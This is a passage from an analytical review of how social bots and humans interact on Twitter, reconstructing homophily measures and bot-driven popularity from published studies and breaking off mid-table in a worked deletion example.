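Other researchers have called a similar pattern heterophily. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman (2018), in *Detecting Influence Campaigns in Social Networks Using the Ising Model*, studied six collections of tweets, including one about Pizzagate, the false claim that a Washington pizzeria hid a child abuse ring. They labelled about 300 accounts in each collection by hand, identifying about 10 percent of them as bots, and classified the rest using BotOrNot with a cut-off of 0.5.

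For each account, they divided its retweets of humans by the number of different humans it retweeted, and did the same for its retweets of bots. They then averaged these rates separately for bots and humans. The last column below is a reconstruction, made by dividing the bots' rate for bots by their rate for humans, doing the same with the humans' two rates, and comparing the results.

| Event | Bots' rate for humans | Bots' rate for bots | Humans' rate for humans | Humans' rate for bots | Relative odds |
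|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizzagate, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2015 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| US presidential debate, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Leaked Macron emails, 2017 | 1.26 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Hungarian election, 2018 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 1.7 |

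In every event, both types of source have a higher rate for humans than for bots. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman conclude that bots are heterophilous and humans homophilous. Guenon des Mesnards, Hunter and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks*, reach the same conclusion from the same events.

The rates don't support this if homophily is measured against a baseline. An account has a rate of at least 1 for a given type if it retweeted anyone of that type, and zero if it didn't. The Pizzagate bots' average of 0.18 for retweeting bots therefore means that at most 18 percent of them retweeted any bot. The averages depend mostly on how many accounts found someone of each type to retweet. Humans are easier to find because there are many more of them, and the measure doesn't adjust for that.

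Comparing bots with humans removes most of this problem, because both groups had the same accounts to choose from. The Pizzagate bots retweeted humans at almost the same rate as humans did (0.99 against 0.98), but they retweeted bots 1.5 times as much as humans did. The relative odds are above 1 in all six events, which suggests mild homophily among bots. These odds are calculated from averages rather than counts, so they only approximate an odds ratio, and labelling errors could easily explain the lowest one (1.2, for Hungary).

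Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues then built a bot detector on this idea. It uses only the retweet network, and assumes that a bot retweeting a human is the most likely kind of retweet and a human retweeting a bot the least likely. It had a higher AUC than BotOrNot on five of the six events. However, its labels would be useless for measuring homophily, because its assumption about who retweets whom would build heterophily into them. Labels from graph neural networks tend to have homophily built in instead.

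### Many bots, little homophily

In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied whether bots loosen the ties between activists. They collected tweets about Black Lives Matter from 7 and 8 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They kept only accounts in the network's 2-core, where each account has ties to at least two others in the core.

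Of the remaining 92,078 accounts, the researchers labelled 50,982 as bots (55 percent) and 27,221 as humans. The other 15 percent had neither label. An account counted as a bot if its Botometer score was above 0.65 and the researchers' own classifier also labelled it a bot. With stricter cut-offs of up to 0.75, the share of bots fell as low as 42 percent.

About 42 percent of interactions were between bots, about 12 percent were between humans, and the remaining 46 percent were mixed. Li and colleagues do not divide the mixed interactions by direction, so the assortativity coefficient r can't be calculated exactly, but it must lie between −0.01 and 0.18. It is −0.01 if bots and humans retweeted each other equally often. It is 0.18 if every mixed interaction ran the same way, which is implausible because it would mean, for example, that no bot ever retweeted a human. Even if one direction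 were twice as common as the other, r would be only 0.01.

The 42 percent of retweets that were between bots is not evidence that bots favoured each other. If the mixed interactions split evenly, bots made 65 percent of all retweets and received 65 percent. Because most of the accounts around them were bots, chance alone would then put 0.65 × 0.65, or 42 percent, of retweets between bots.

On 1 and 2 September 2020, the bot-to-bot share of interactions about Black Lives Matter had risen to 68 percent and the human-to-human share had fallen to 6 percent. The same calculation gives an r between 0.16 and 0.24, so some homophily had appeared. But most of the change came from people leaving. In September, 12 percent of the bots and 5 percent of the humans from the June network were still retweeting posts about the movement.

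Li and colleagues' network design could make r too high. They kept self-retweets and also gave an account a tie to itself when it posted original tweets. If their interaction shares include these ties, some of the 42 percent and the 12 percent does not represent contact between accounts, and removing the ties would lower r, possibly below zero.

### How often people retweet bots

Other studies give figures only for whom humans retweet. These aren't enough to calculate r, but they show how much attention bots receive from people.

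Shao and colleagues, who tracked links to unreliable news sites around the 2016 US election, found that humans did most of the retweeting and retweeted bots as much as they retweeted other humans. They conclude that people collectively can't tell whether a bot or a human shared an article from these sites. If "as much" means equal numbers of retweets, bots received half of the retweets by humans, which is far above their 6 percent share of accounts but closer to their 31 percent share of tweets.

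This does not show that people in general retweet bots so readily, because every retweeter in the collection had chosen to share an article from an unreliable site. They probably cared about the article's content, and bots supplied a large part of that content. They may not have cared or noticed who had posted it.

Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020), in *Down the bot hole*, studied 98 million tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections, posted over a year by 943,126 accounts. Botometer labelled 184,545 of the accounts, about 20 percent, as bots. One third of humans' retweets were of content that came from bots, which Luceri and colleagues called alarming.

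For retweets, it makes more sense to compare bots' share of retweets with their share of posts than with their share of accounts, because each post is another opportunity to be retweeted. Bots wrote 5.7 million original tweets and humans wrote 9.6 million, so bots wrote 37 percent of the posts available to retweet. About a third of people's retweets were of bots, which is slightly less than expected from bots' share of posts, but more than expected from their 20 percent share of accounts.

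Bots made 32.7 million of the 72.2 million retweets in these data, or 45 percent. If more than a third of the bots' retweets were of other bots, r would be positive, and if fewer were, it would be negative.

Missing tweets could change this result. The researchers started from a published list of 171 million tweet IDs and downloaded the tweets again in December 2019, when 74 percent were still available. The missing tweets included those from accounts Twitter had since suspended. If those accounts were mostly bots, people retweeted bots more often in 2018 than the researchers measured.

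In a sample covering all topics, Varol and colleagues also found that humans retweet bots. They suggest this is because some bots post interesting content. People also follow harmless bots, such as those that share news. This fits Gilani and colleagues' definition, under which a person who retweets a CNN headline is retweeting a bot.

### Replies and mentions

Bots write more replies than people do, but people seldom reply to bots. In the midterm data, the average bot posted 10 replies and 177 retweets, while the average human posted 5 replies and 52 retweets. Gilani and colleagues also found that bots replied about twice as often as humans, except among accounts with over 9 million followers, where celebrities replied to fans nearly as often as bots replied to queries.

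Humans interact with bots much less than bots interact with humans. Luceri and colleagues found that people interacted with bots less through replies than through retweets. Varol and colleagues found a starker difference, with humans retweeting bots but showing no interest in mentioning them. People can retweet any post they find interesting, but a mention usually makes sense only if someone might read it and answer.

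The same study found that bots mention different accounts than they retweet. Simple bots mostly retweeted other simple bots but often mentioned accounts with bot scores around 0.5. More sophisticated bots retweeted humans but did not mention them. Varol and colleagues suggest that these bots may have been unable to hold a meaningful conversation. That was in 2015, before language models could write convincing replies, so this limit has probably weakened.

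Gilani and colleagues drew a network of replies and mentions around accounts with over 9 million followers and another around accounts with about 100,000. They describe strong assortative behaviour in both, with few ties between bots and humans. Humans had more ties among themselves than bots did in the first network, but fewer in the second. The paper suggests that mixed ties are rare because people may suspect that a message is automated and ignore it, or because simple bots may be unable to answer people who write to them.

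The paper gives no mixing table for replies, so r can't be calculated for them. The researchers also labelled only 3,535 accounts, while each network includes everyone who interacted with the selected accounts, so it isn't clear how they knew which of the rest were bots. The separation could also come from the small number of accounts at the centre of the first network, since they labelled only 24 bots and 26 humans of that size. If the bots are mainly broadcasters and the humans mainly celebrities, their viewers and fans would form separate groups whether bots or humans ran the accounts.

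In the Catalan data, retweets made up 74 percent of the interactions from bots to humans, and mentions made up 25 percent. That leaves about 1 percent for replies, although bots wrote 38.8 percent of all replies. Both figures can be true if replies were rare in the whole conversation. The merged r of 0.08 therefore mostly describes retweets and is almost no evidence about replies.

Mentions on X may now follow a very different pattern. People can mention Grok, X's own AI assistant, under a post and get a public answer. Like an exchange with a customer service account, this adds one mention from a human to a bot and one from the bot to the human. If such exchanges are common, the human-to-bot cell of a mention table would no longer be nearly empty, and r could fall below zero even if people and bots otherwise behaved as they did in 2015. These exchanges would barely change the retweet table.

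### Bots and the most popular accounts

Several studies report that bots concentrate on accounts that are already popular. To test this for the Catalan referendum, Stella and colleagues kept only strong ties, in which one account had both retweeted another and either mentioned or replied to it. This left about 12,000 accounts and 16,000 ties, in two camps that the researchers identified as supporters and opponents of independence. Bots made up 18 percent of the supporters and 12 percent of the opponents.

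They then ranked the humans twice, by the number of ties they received from bots and by the number they received from other humans. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Ignoring equal ranks, a person who was more popular than another among humans had an 81 percent chance of also being more popular among bots. The same comparison for the popularity of bots gave a correlation of 0.75.

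Stella and colleagues interpret the correlation between the ties people receive from bots and from humans as strategic targeting of influential people. In support, they report that the correlation vanished in randomised networks that kept the overall distribution of ties. But if each account had kept its own number of incoming ties, some correlation should have survived, because someone who receives a thousand ties will get many from both bots and humans by chance. Its disappearance suggests that the randomisation also changed which accounts were popular, so the test does not rule out that popular accounts receive more ties from both by chance.

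Bots and people may retweet similar accounts because they see much the same posts. A bot that retweets every popular post with a given hashtag will mostly retweet the accounts that people also retweet, even if its operator chose none of them. The researchers read 2,413 tweets and found that bots mainly passed on news headlines from popular accounts, which fits this explanation. A correlation of 0.62 shows that bots and humans favoured similar accounts, but it doesn't show that bots favoured popular accounts more than humans did.

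The evidence from mentions is stronger because it compares bots with humans. Shao and colleagues examined every tweet that linked to one of the 1,000 most viral stories from unreliable sites and also mentioned or replied to someone. They divided the accounts that posted them into three groups by bot score. Tweets generally tended to mention popular people, but the accounts with the highest scores mentioned people with even more followers, by both the mean and the median. The visibility of popular accounts can't easily explain this difference, because all three groups were sharing the same stories.

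Shao and colleagues suggest that bot operators hope the person mentioned will share the story. One bot mentioned Donald Trump 19 times, and a few accounts that persistent can affect an average but would hardly change the median.

The studies appear to contradict each other about where bots stand in the network. Stella and colleagues place them at the periphery. The average human scored 1.8 times as high as the average bot on PageRank, which gives an account a high score if well-connected accounts link to it. Luceri and colleagues used k-core decomposition, which depends on how many ties an account has to other well-connected accounts. They found bots in the most central part of the midterm network, especially hyperactive bots and those that had been there longest.

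A bot can be deep inside a network's k-core and still have a low PageRank. If it retweets 500 busy accounts, it has 500 ties, which can put it deep inside a k-core that counts ties in either direction. If nobody retweets it, its PageRank stays at the minimum. This kind of k-core position reflects how active an account is, not whether others retweet it. In the midterm data, about 19,000 hyperactive bots, 2 percent of the accounts, produced 30.6 million tweets, 31 percent of the total.

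A later paper by De Domenico and Sandra González-Bailón, *Bots are Less Central than Verified Accounts during Contentious Political Events*, covers the Catalan referendum and the 2018 French yellow vest protests, according to FBK, the Italian research institute where De Domenico worked. The title gives the main result. At the time, verified accounts mostly belonged to public figures, journalists and organisations whose identity Twitter had checked.

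### Why the results differ

The table below compares the reconstructed results. The Black Lives Matter figures are based on the assumption that mixed interactions split evenly by direction. The Catalan figures also include mentions and replies.

| Data | Share of bots' interactions that go to bots | Share of humans' interactions that go to bots | Odds ratio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in four size groups, April 2016 | 75% | 33% | 6 | 0.41 |
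| Catalan referendum, 2017 | 10% | 4% | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| Catalan referendum, smallest shares swapped | 14% | 3% | 6 | 0.15 |
| US midterm elections, 2018 | not known | 33% | not known | not known |
| Black Lives Matter, June 2020 | 65% | 66% | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The share of bots' retweets or mentions that went to other bots ranged from 10 to 75 percent, varying far more than the odds ratios did. In the 2016 and 2017 data, bots were clearly more likely than humans to retweet or mention a bot, and the results for the six political events were in the same direction. Only the Black Lives Matter network showed no difference.

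Findings vary partly because studies define bots differently. Gilani and colleagues counted CNN as a bot, while Stella and colleagues describe the popular accounts whose headlines bots retweeted as human. Suppose, as an invented example, that news outlets received half of the interactions from bots to humans in the Catalan data and a quarter of those between humans. Counting the outlets as bots would raise r from 0.08 to 0.22. The same change would lower r if people retweeted news more than bots did.

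An r of 0.41 probably overstates the separation between bots and humans on Twitter as a whole in 2016, even if every label was right, because the labelled set had a larger share of bots. Bots made up 43 percent of the accounts in Gilani and colleagues' set, but Varol and colleagues estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots. If bots were 12 percent of accounts, retweeted 2.2 times as much as humans, and both types had the same relative preference for each kind of target as in the labelled set, r would be 0.31.

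Trimming also affects the bot share. The Black Lives Matter network left out accounts tied to only one other account, which removes many casual users but few busy bots. It is hard to say how much of the 55 percent bot share comes from trimming, the detector or the protests themselves. A mixing table for the untrimmed network would help separate these effects.

The topic also affects which accounts there are to retweet. During the Catalan referendum, much of what people wanted to share came from politicians, activists and news outlets, and bots wrote little of it. Bots received only 5 percent of interactions, so even a bot that strongly favored other bots would have found few suitable posts. In the collection of links to unreliable sites, by contrast, bots posted many of the articles, so people might retweet bots often there even if they almost never did during the referendum.

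Some studies used the word heterophily for results that others would call homophily. Bots were nearly a third of the users in the Catalan data but received only about 10 percent of bots' interactions, which is strongly heterophilous relative to their share of accounts. But bots received only 5 percent of all interactions, so relative to that baseline they were homophilous. Guenon des Mesnards and Zaman, who called the Pizzagate bots heterophilous, did not adjust for the number of accounts of each type or for their popularity. Bots can fit both descriptions if they mostly retweet people but give a larger share of their retweets to bots than people do.

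## How mixing between bots and humans shapes popularity

Bots can change who is popular by adding their own retweets to an account's total and by leading people to retweet, mention or follow accounts they would otherwise have ignored. Researchers can observe the first effect directly in recorded data, but evidence for the second comes mainly from simulations and a few experiments.

### The bot-sourced share

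Suppose an account receives p retweets, and a fraction s of them come from bots. This fraction is its bot-sourced share. Without the bots' retweets, the account keeps

p(1 − s)

so an account with 1,000 retweets and a bot-sourced share of 0.3 keeps 700.

Bots raise an account's share of all retweets only if s, the fraction of its retweets made by bots, is above S, the fraction of all retweets in the network made by bots. Removing the bots' retweets multiplies the account's share by (1 − s) / (1 − S). If s is the same for every account, it equals S, and bots inflate every total without changing any account's share or rank.

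Homophily raises s for bots and lowers it for humans. With two types of account, the assortativity coefficient r is positive exactly when bots supply a larger fraction of the retweets that bots receive than of those that humans receive. The reconstructed mixing tables from the previous section give these shares (the Catalan figures include mentions and replies):

| Data | Bot-sourced share, bots | Bot-sourced share, humans | Bots' share of all retweets received | The same without bots' retweets |
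|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in four size groups, April 2016 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Catalan referendum, 2017 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Black Lives Matter, June 2020 | 65% | 66% | 65% | 66% |

In the 2016 sample, bots received most of the retweets only because other bots retweeted them so much. In the Black Lives Matter network, bots made about two thirds of all retweets but had almost no effect on the balance between bots and humans.

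These are averages for each type, but a ranking depends on individual accounts. If bot retweets are removed, an account with 1,000 retweets, 15 percent of them from bots, drops to 850. A rival with 900 retweets, 5 percent of them from bots, drops to 855 and moves ahead. Small differences in the bot share s can therefore reorder accounts with similar totals. An account with ten times as many retweets as its rival stays ahead unless bots supplied more than 90 percent of them.

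Bots make popularity more concentrated if s, their share of a person's retweets, rises with popularity, as when they retweet celebrities, and less concentrated if it falls, as when they work for obscure customers. For example, if three people have 600, 300 and 100 retweets, the top person has 60 percent of the total. If bots supplied half of the top person's retweets and a fifth of everyone else's, that share would be 48 percent without bots. If bots supplied a fifth of the top person's and half of everyone else's, it would be 71 percent without them.

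### When popularity attracts more popularity

This arithmetic treats people's retweets as fixed, but people may retweet an account partly because it is already popular. The standard model of this process is preferential attachment, which Barabási and Albert proposed in 1999. In this model, accounts join a network one at a time, and each new account is more likely to connect to accounts that already have many ties.

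Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, added homophily to this model. The probability that newcomer j connects to account i is

Πᵢ = hᵢⱼkᵢ / Σₗ hₗⱼkₗ

Here kᵢ is the number of ties i already has. In the simplest version, hᵢⱼ is h within a group and 1 − h between groups, as in Karimi and Oliveira's model. When h is 0.8, an account with 10 ties in the newcomer's own group is as attractive as an account with 40 ties in the other group. Neither group has a preference when h is 0.5.

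If the minority is 20 percent of accounts, its share of all ties changes with h as follows:

| h | Mixing | Minority's share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone connects only to the other group | 50% |
| 0.5 | No preference | 20% |
| 0.8 | Strong homophily | about 16% |
| 1 | Everyone connects only to their own group | 20% |

The figure for 0.8 comes from solving the model's equations. The minority does worst when homophily is strong but incomplete, because it attracts few newcomers from the majority and still loses some of its own to the majority's most popular accounts. At complete homophily, it no longer competes with the majority. When homophily is between 0.5 and 1, the minority is underrepresented among the most connected accounts, especially at the very top. *Stronger together?* (2024) uses the term "homophily trap" for cases where a minority loses opportunities by connecting more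 with its own members, and finds that the threshold for this does not depend on how homophilous the majority is.

Applied directly to bots, the model predicts that homophily makes them less popular. But two of its assumptions don't suit retweets. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Visibility of minorities in social networks*, the preprint of the same study, that the model assumes all accounts are equally active. It also assumes that ties have no direction, so a bot that retweeted 1,000 people would gain 1,000 ties and become attractive to newcomers even if nobody had ever retweeted it.

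Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, removed both assumptions. In their model, ties have a direction, only incoming ties attract more ties, and some accounts are much more active than others. They ranked the accounts by PageRank. When they made only the minority more active, the ranking shifted against the majority.

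The directed rule has a simple long-run solution if both groups have the same h, above 0.5. Let a be the fraction of all retweets that bots make. The fraction they receive settles at

(a + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With h at 0.8, bots that make 30 percent of retweets end up receiving 17 percent. If they make 40 percent they receive 33 percent, and if they make 60 percent they receive 67 percent. The number of bot accounts doesn't appear in the formula. Homophily reduces the popularity of whichever group makes fewer than half of the retweets, so a small group of hyperactive bots can benefit from it as a majority would.

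The evidence for this is mixed. In the Catalan data, bots made 21 percent of interactions and received only 5 percent, as the formula predicts. In the 2016 sample, they made 64 percent of retweets and received 60 percent, although the formula predicts that they would receive more than they made. One reason may be that many bots choose accounts without regard to popularity, for example by retweeting a fixed list or a paying customer.

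Espín-Noboa and colleagues studied a retweet network with an active, homophilous minority, although its members are not necessarily bots. Of its 4,971 Twitter users, 11 percent were labelled hateful based on their tweets. These users made 33 percent of the ties and received 35 percent. They supplied 71 percent of the ties that hateful users received, but only 12 percent of those that everyone else received. Still, a model with preferential attachment and no homophily reproduced the inequalities in the ranking better than a model with both. Strong homophily in a retweet network therefore does not necessarily determine its ranking.

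### Bots that people follow

Bots can also affect popularity by getting people to follow them, since followers see what the bots share and may pass it on. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) describes a simulation of this in which each account has a short news feed and either posts something new or reshares a post from its feed. Bots post material of zero quality that can look appealing. The researchers varied the probability that a human follows any given bot, which they call infiltration, and measured the average quality of the posts circulating among humans.

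Quality fell abruptly once infiltration, the chance that a person follows a given bot, reached about 1 percent. At that level, bots can reach far more than 1 percent of people. With 100 bots, 63 percent of people follow at least one, and with 1,000 bots, the average person follows ten.

A later version of the study, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, used a real follower network of about 10,000 Twitter accounts. The model's users also prefer recent posts and posts that more of the accounts they follow have shared. The results, compared with a network without bad actors, were:

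| Tactic | Infiltration | Quality that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | less than half |
| Bad actors' posts get 32 times the exposure | 1% | less than 70% |
| Bad actors' posts are as appealing as possible | 1% | about 70% |
| All three combined | 10% | 30% |

In this version, about 70 percent of the quality remained at 1 percent infiltration even with maximum appeal, so 1 percent infiltration alone is very unlikely to have caused a collapse. It is safer to conclude that infiltration did more damage than either of the other tactics. The 1 percent threshold comes from the 2019 model.

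In both versions, bots could do harm without targeting people with many followers. Lou and colleagues found that targeting them was slightly more harmful than reaching people at random when infiltration was low, but less harmful when it was above 1 percent. With targeting, popular users' feeds filled up with bots' posts, while many people with few followers never followed a bot. Bots that concentrate on popular people, as some did in Catalonia, may do less damage than bots that reach many ordinary users.

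These simulations measure the quality of what spreads, not the popularity of accounts, but they show how homophily could limit the indirect effect. In the model, if no human follows a bot, the bots are isolated and harmless, however much they retweet each other. This isolation protects people less on real platforms, because they can see an account's retweet count without following the bots that raised it, and recommendation systems may use that count too.

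Lou and colleagues also compared their model with Shao and colleagues' data on links to unreliable news sites. For articles from these sites, human tweets increased more than proportionally with bot tweets. For fact-checking articles, the increase was proportional. Lou and colleagues interpret the difference as amplification by bots. But some false stories may instead have appealed strongly to people and also attracted bots that select popular posts. The relationship alone can't show which group responded to the other.

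Recorded data could also understate the effect because of the star problem, as Truong and colleagues point out.

### The Italian bot squads

In *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019), Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues studied bots that retweeted popular politicians. They collected 1.08 million tweets about migration from Libya to Italy, posted by 127,275 accounts between 23 January and 22 February 2019. A detector that uses only profile data labelled 9,396 of the accounts (7 percent) as bots.

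The researchers then compared the network with a null model that preserves the number of tweets and retweets each account made and the number of retweets each tweet received. They kept only the ties between authors and retweeters that this activity could not explain. Of the 14,883 accounts that remained, 2.5 percent were bots. Most of the bots had therefore retweeted in a way consistent with chance, given their activity and the tweets' popularity.

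Caldarelli and colleagues ranked the remaining authors with an algorithm that gives high scores to accounts whose retweeters also retweet other important accounts. Matteo Salvini, then Italy's interior minister, came first, and Giorgia Meloni, who led the right-wing party Brothers of Italy, came fourth. Bots made up 2.3 percent of Salvini's 3,473 retained retweeters and 3.2 percent of Meloni's 1,303. For the other 18 accounts in the top 20, the share ranged from 0 to 1.3 percent, below the network average of about 2.2 percent.

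The paper concludes that the strongest accounts had more bots among their retweeters than expected, but only two of the twenty did. Salvini had about 80 bots, compared with 76 expected from the network average, a difference that chance can easily explain. Meloni had 42 instead of the expected 29. For a single account, a gap of that size would arise by chance 1–2% of the time, so finding one among twenty accounts is not very surprising.

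Bots "amplified" these politicians in the sense that they retweeted them. But without the bots, Salvini would keep almost 98 percent of those retweeters and remain far ahead of everyone else. Meloni would fall from second to third, with 1,261 remaining retweeters against a journalist's 1,266, because the two were almost level to begin with.

These percentages count accounts, but popularity here means the number of retweets. If each bot in this group had retweeted Salvini ten times as often as each human did, bots would have supplied 19 percent of his retweets from the group. The paper doesn't report how many retweets came from each type of account, or measure whether people retweeted Salvini because a bot had shown them his posts.

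The "squads" in the title are bots that retweeted more than one popular account. In the largest group, 22 human accounts shared 22 bots, and nine of those accounts were among the top ten authors. One right-wing account shared all its bots with both Salvini and Meloni. A single operator may have run these bots, but separately run bots that each retweeted right-wing politicians would also overlap. All 20 top authors belonged to the same political camp, so their human retweeters probably overlapped as well. The paper does not compare the two overlaps, though doing so would help distinguish coordination from shared politics.

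The bot labels add more uncertainty. The detector classified over 95 percent of its training accounts correctly, but those included fake accounts that researchers had bought. If it mislabeled 5 percent of the people in the migration data as bots and caught 95 percent of the bots, about two thirds of the 9,396 accounts labeled as bots would be people.

### Purchased retweets

Some accounts get all of their retweets from bots. *Characterizing Retweet Bots* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2021) builds on an experiment by Golbeck, who created an account with no followers, posted deliberately uninteresting tweets and bought 100 retweets for each. Elmas and colleagues examined the accounts that had retweeted 18 of these tweets and found 862 that Twitter had not suspended. They also studied 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same posts as the known bots.

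Essentially all of the tweets' retweets came from bots, so their popularity was zero when bots were excluded. The bots themselves were not popular. Of these accounts, 58 percent of the unsuspended ones and 98 percent of the suspended ones had never been retweeted. The researchers found no retweet bot that followed another.

These bots would therefore produce very little homophily if their customers were human. If a customer's account were automated, the same purchase would count as 100 bot-to-bot retweets, so the mixing table depends on whether the customers are human or automated, even though the bots behave the same way.

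Purchased bots are not always hyperactive. The purchased accounts averaged 12 tweets and retweets a day, compared with 10 for accounts that earlier studies had labelled human. Only 16 percent of the bots had ever exceeded 50 in a day, compared with 42 percent of the humans. Their coordination distinguished them from humans. Consecutive retweets of a promoted post were 3.4 seconds apart on average, compared with 1,469 seconds for posts that humans had retweeted a similar number of times.

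Many of the unsuspended accounts appear to have belonged to real people before they were hijacked. They had posted normally for years, then retweeted heavily between March and August 2017, and 33 of their owners tweeted that they had been hacked. A researcher who labels such an account a bot for its whole history will count the owner's earlier retweets as bot activity, and so overstate the share of retweets that the retweeted users received from bots.

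The bots' median delay in retweeting a post was 8 to 18 minutes for most suspended accounts and 60 to 80 minutes for most of the others. Elmas and colleagues suggest that some customers wait to see whether a post gets genuine attention and buy retweets only if it doesn't. If so, s would be highest for posts that few people had retweeted, and the purchases would make popularity look less concentrated than it is among people. Bots from other vendors may work differently. The tweets in the experiment were deliberately uninteresting, so it can't show whether bought retweets attract real ones.

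### Bots that became popular with people

A bot on aNobii, a social network for book lovers, attracted a great deal of human attention without help from other bots. Aiello, Deplano and colleagues (2014) describe the bot in *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*. They built it to collect data by visiting users' profiles about twice a month from an account with a blank profile. In July 2010 the site changed its settings so that each visit left a trace in the visited user's private guestbook, and people began writing to the account.

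By the end of the experiment, the bot had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 users and over 66,000 visits to its profile. In December 2011, only one user, a well-known writer, had received messages from more people. When the researchers paused the bot's own visits for about seven months, the messages almost stopped, and they returned when the bot's visits resumed.

This is good evidence that the visits caused the attention, because they were the account's only activity and the attention stopped and started with them. The closest equivalent on Twitter is a bot that gets noticed by following or mentioning people, though Twitter's rules on automated mentions would now restrict such a bot. Messages are a poor measure of approval because some people wrote out of curiosity or concern about their privacy.

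The bot later sent about 3,000 messages that each suggested another user to connect with. Of the 361 recipients who added a contact in the next 36 hours, 52 percent added the person the bot had suggested. Some of the suggestions came from an algorithm that predicted whom people would want to know, so not every accepted suggestion shows the bot's own influence.

Bots can also gain human followers by resembling the people they want to reach. Hosseini Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour (2019), in *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?*, ran 256 bots on Twitter in two rounds of 40 days. In the second round, bots that shared both interests and contacts with the people around them gained 209 followers on average, compared with 80 for bots that shared neither. The more successful bots also retweeted and liked more, which may explain some of the difference.

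The first round tested whether bots benefit from starting out by following other bots, and showed no clear advantage. These bots ended up with about as many followers, not counting the researchers' own bots, as those that began by following other kinds of accounts. Their influence scores were lower than those of bots that began by following very well-connected users.

### Popularity on a site for AI agents

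Moltbook is a discussion site built for AI agents, which post and reply to each other. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, downloaded its accessible posts on 2 February 2026 and built a network of replies. The network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 ties, each showing that one agent had replied to another at least once. The top 10 percent of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Hou and Ji call this extreme inequality, but they don't give a comparable figure for a human network.

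Incoming ties on Moltbook are no more concentrated than would be expected from preferential attachment alone, a simple rule in which popular accounts attract more ties. In the original model, which has no homophily, the top tenth of accounts receives about 55 percent of incoming ties if each newcomer makes nine, roughly the average on Moltbook. The site's design may also contribute to the concentration, for example if agents mostly see posts that already have many replies.

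If all the accounts are automated, the bot-sourced share is 1 for every account, and deleting the bots would leave no accounts to rank. Moltbook shows that automated accounts can concentrate attention on a few automated accounts without human users, but not how they would affect people's popularity on a platform with both bots and humans. Hou and Ji note that people design the agents and write their instructions, so some of the attention may reflect human choices.

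### Do popular bots owe their popularity to other bots?

Homophily, indicated by a positive r, can occur even when popular bots are retweeted only by humans, so it does not by itself show that bots become popular because other bots retweet them. Suppose an automated news feed receives 900 retweets, all from people, while 99 small bots receive three each from one another. Bots supply about 25 percent of the retweets that these 100 accounts receive. If bots supply only 10 percent of the retweets that humans receive, r is positive, even though all of the popular bot's retweets came from people.

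An r of zero doesn't show how popular bots are either, because bots can be very popular with both groups, as in the earlier example from Karimi and Oliveira.

To show that a popular bot owes its popularity to other bots, a researcher has to find the share of its retweets that come from bots and show that it would lose its position without them. The 2016 sample comes closest to this on real data, since other bots supplied 80 percent of bots' retweets. But that is an average over all the bots, including large news organisations, and Gilani and colleagues do not report the share for each account. In the Catalan data, bots got most of their popularity from people, who supplied 60 percent of the interactions that bots received.

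Golbeck's account meets the test if an account that buys retweets counts as a bot, because all its popularity came from bots. The bots that sold the retweets fail it, since most of them had no popularity. Moltbook meets it only because nearly all the accounts on the site are bots, and aNobii is a clear counterexample.

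## Removing bots and measuring popularity again

Researchers can test whether bots changed an account's rank by deleting the bots from the recorded network and ranking the accounts again. *BOTTER* (Pastor-Galindo, Gómez Mármol and Martínez Pérez, 2021) compared 15 earlier studies of Twitter bots and found only two that had disconnected the bots to see what changed. The published tests, including the one in *BOTTER*, use Twitter data from 2016 to 2019, and most measure something other than popularity.

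### What to delete

A removal test has five steps:

1. Label the accounts, delete self-retweets, and count the retweets each account received.
2. Choose what to delete. *Retweeter deletion* takes out every retweet that a bot made but keeps the bots as authors. *Full deletion* takes out the bot accounts, along with every retweet they made or received.
3. Count the retweets again.
4. Compare the top accounts' share, the Gini coefficient and the order of the accounts before and after.
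5. Run controls that delete the same number of retweets at random, or the retweets of humans who were as active as the bots.

Retweeter deletion removes only the retweets made by bots, which shows how much they inflated each count. An automated earthquake feed would keep any retweets it got from people. Full deletion measures popularity among people alone, so it removes the earthquake feed along with the spam.

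Full deletion is therefore more sensitive to how a study defines and detects bots. Under Gilani and colleagues' definition, it would remove CNN and Fox News. Using a cut-off score to identify bots can also remove news organizations by accident. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) ranked the most influential accounts in Twitter conversations about COVID-19 and found that @FoxNews, @MSNBC and @CBSNews all scored above 0.5 on the detector Bot-Hunter.

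Identifying bots by Twitter suspensions instead of a bot detector can change which accounts lose retweets when bots are removed. *Brexit and bots* (2021) examined who retweeted prominent politicians around the 2019 UK election. The share of detected bots rose among the retweeters of all the politicians, but the share of suspended accounts rose mainly among Donald Trump's and, to a lesser extent, Boris Johnson's. Deleting detected bots would take retweets from every politician, while deleting suspended accounts would take the most from Trump and Johnson.

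### A worked example

Suppose the 1,000 retweets in the invented table with an r of 0.26 went to five accounts. A, B and E are humans, and C and D are bots.

| Account | Retweets received | From bots | After retweeter deletion | After full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (human) | 600 | 60 | 540 | 540 |
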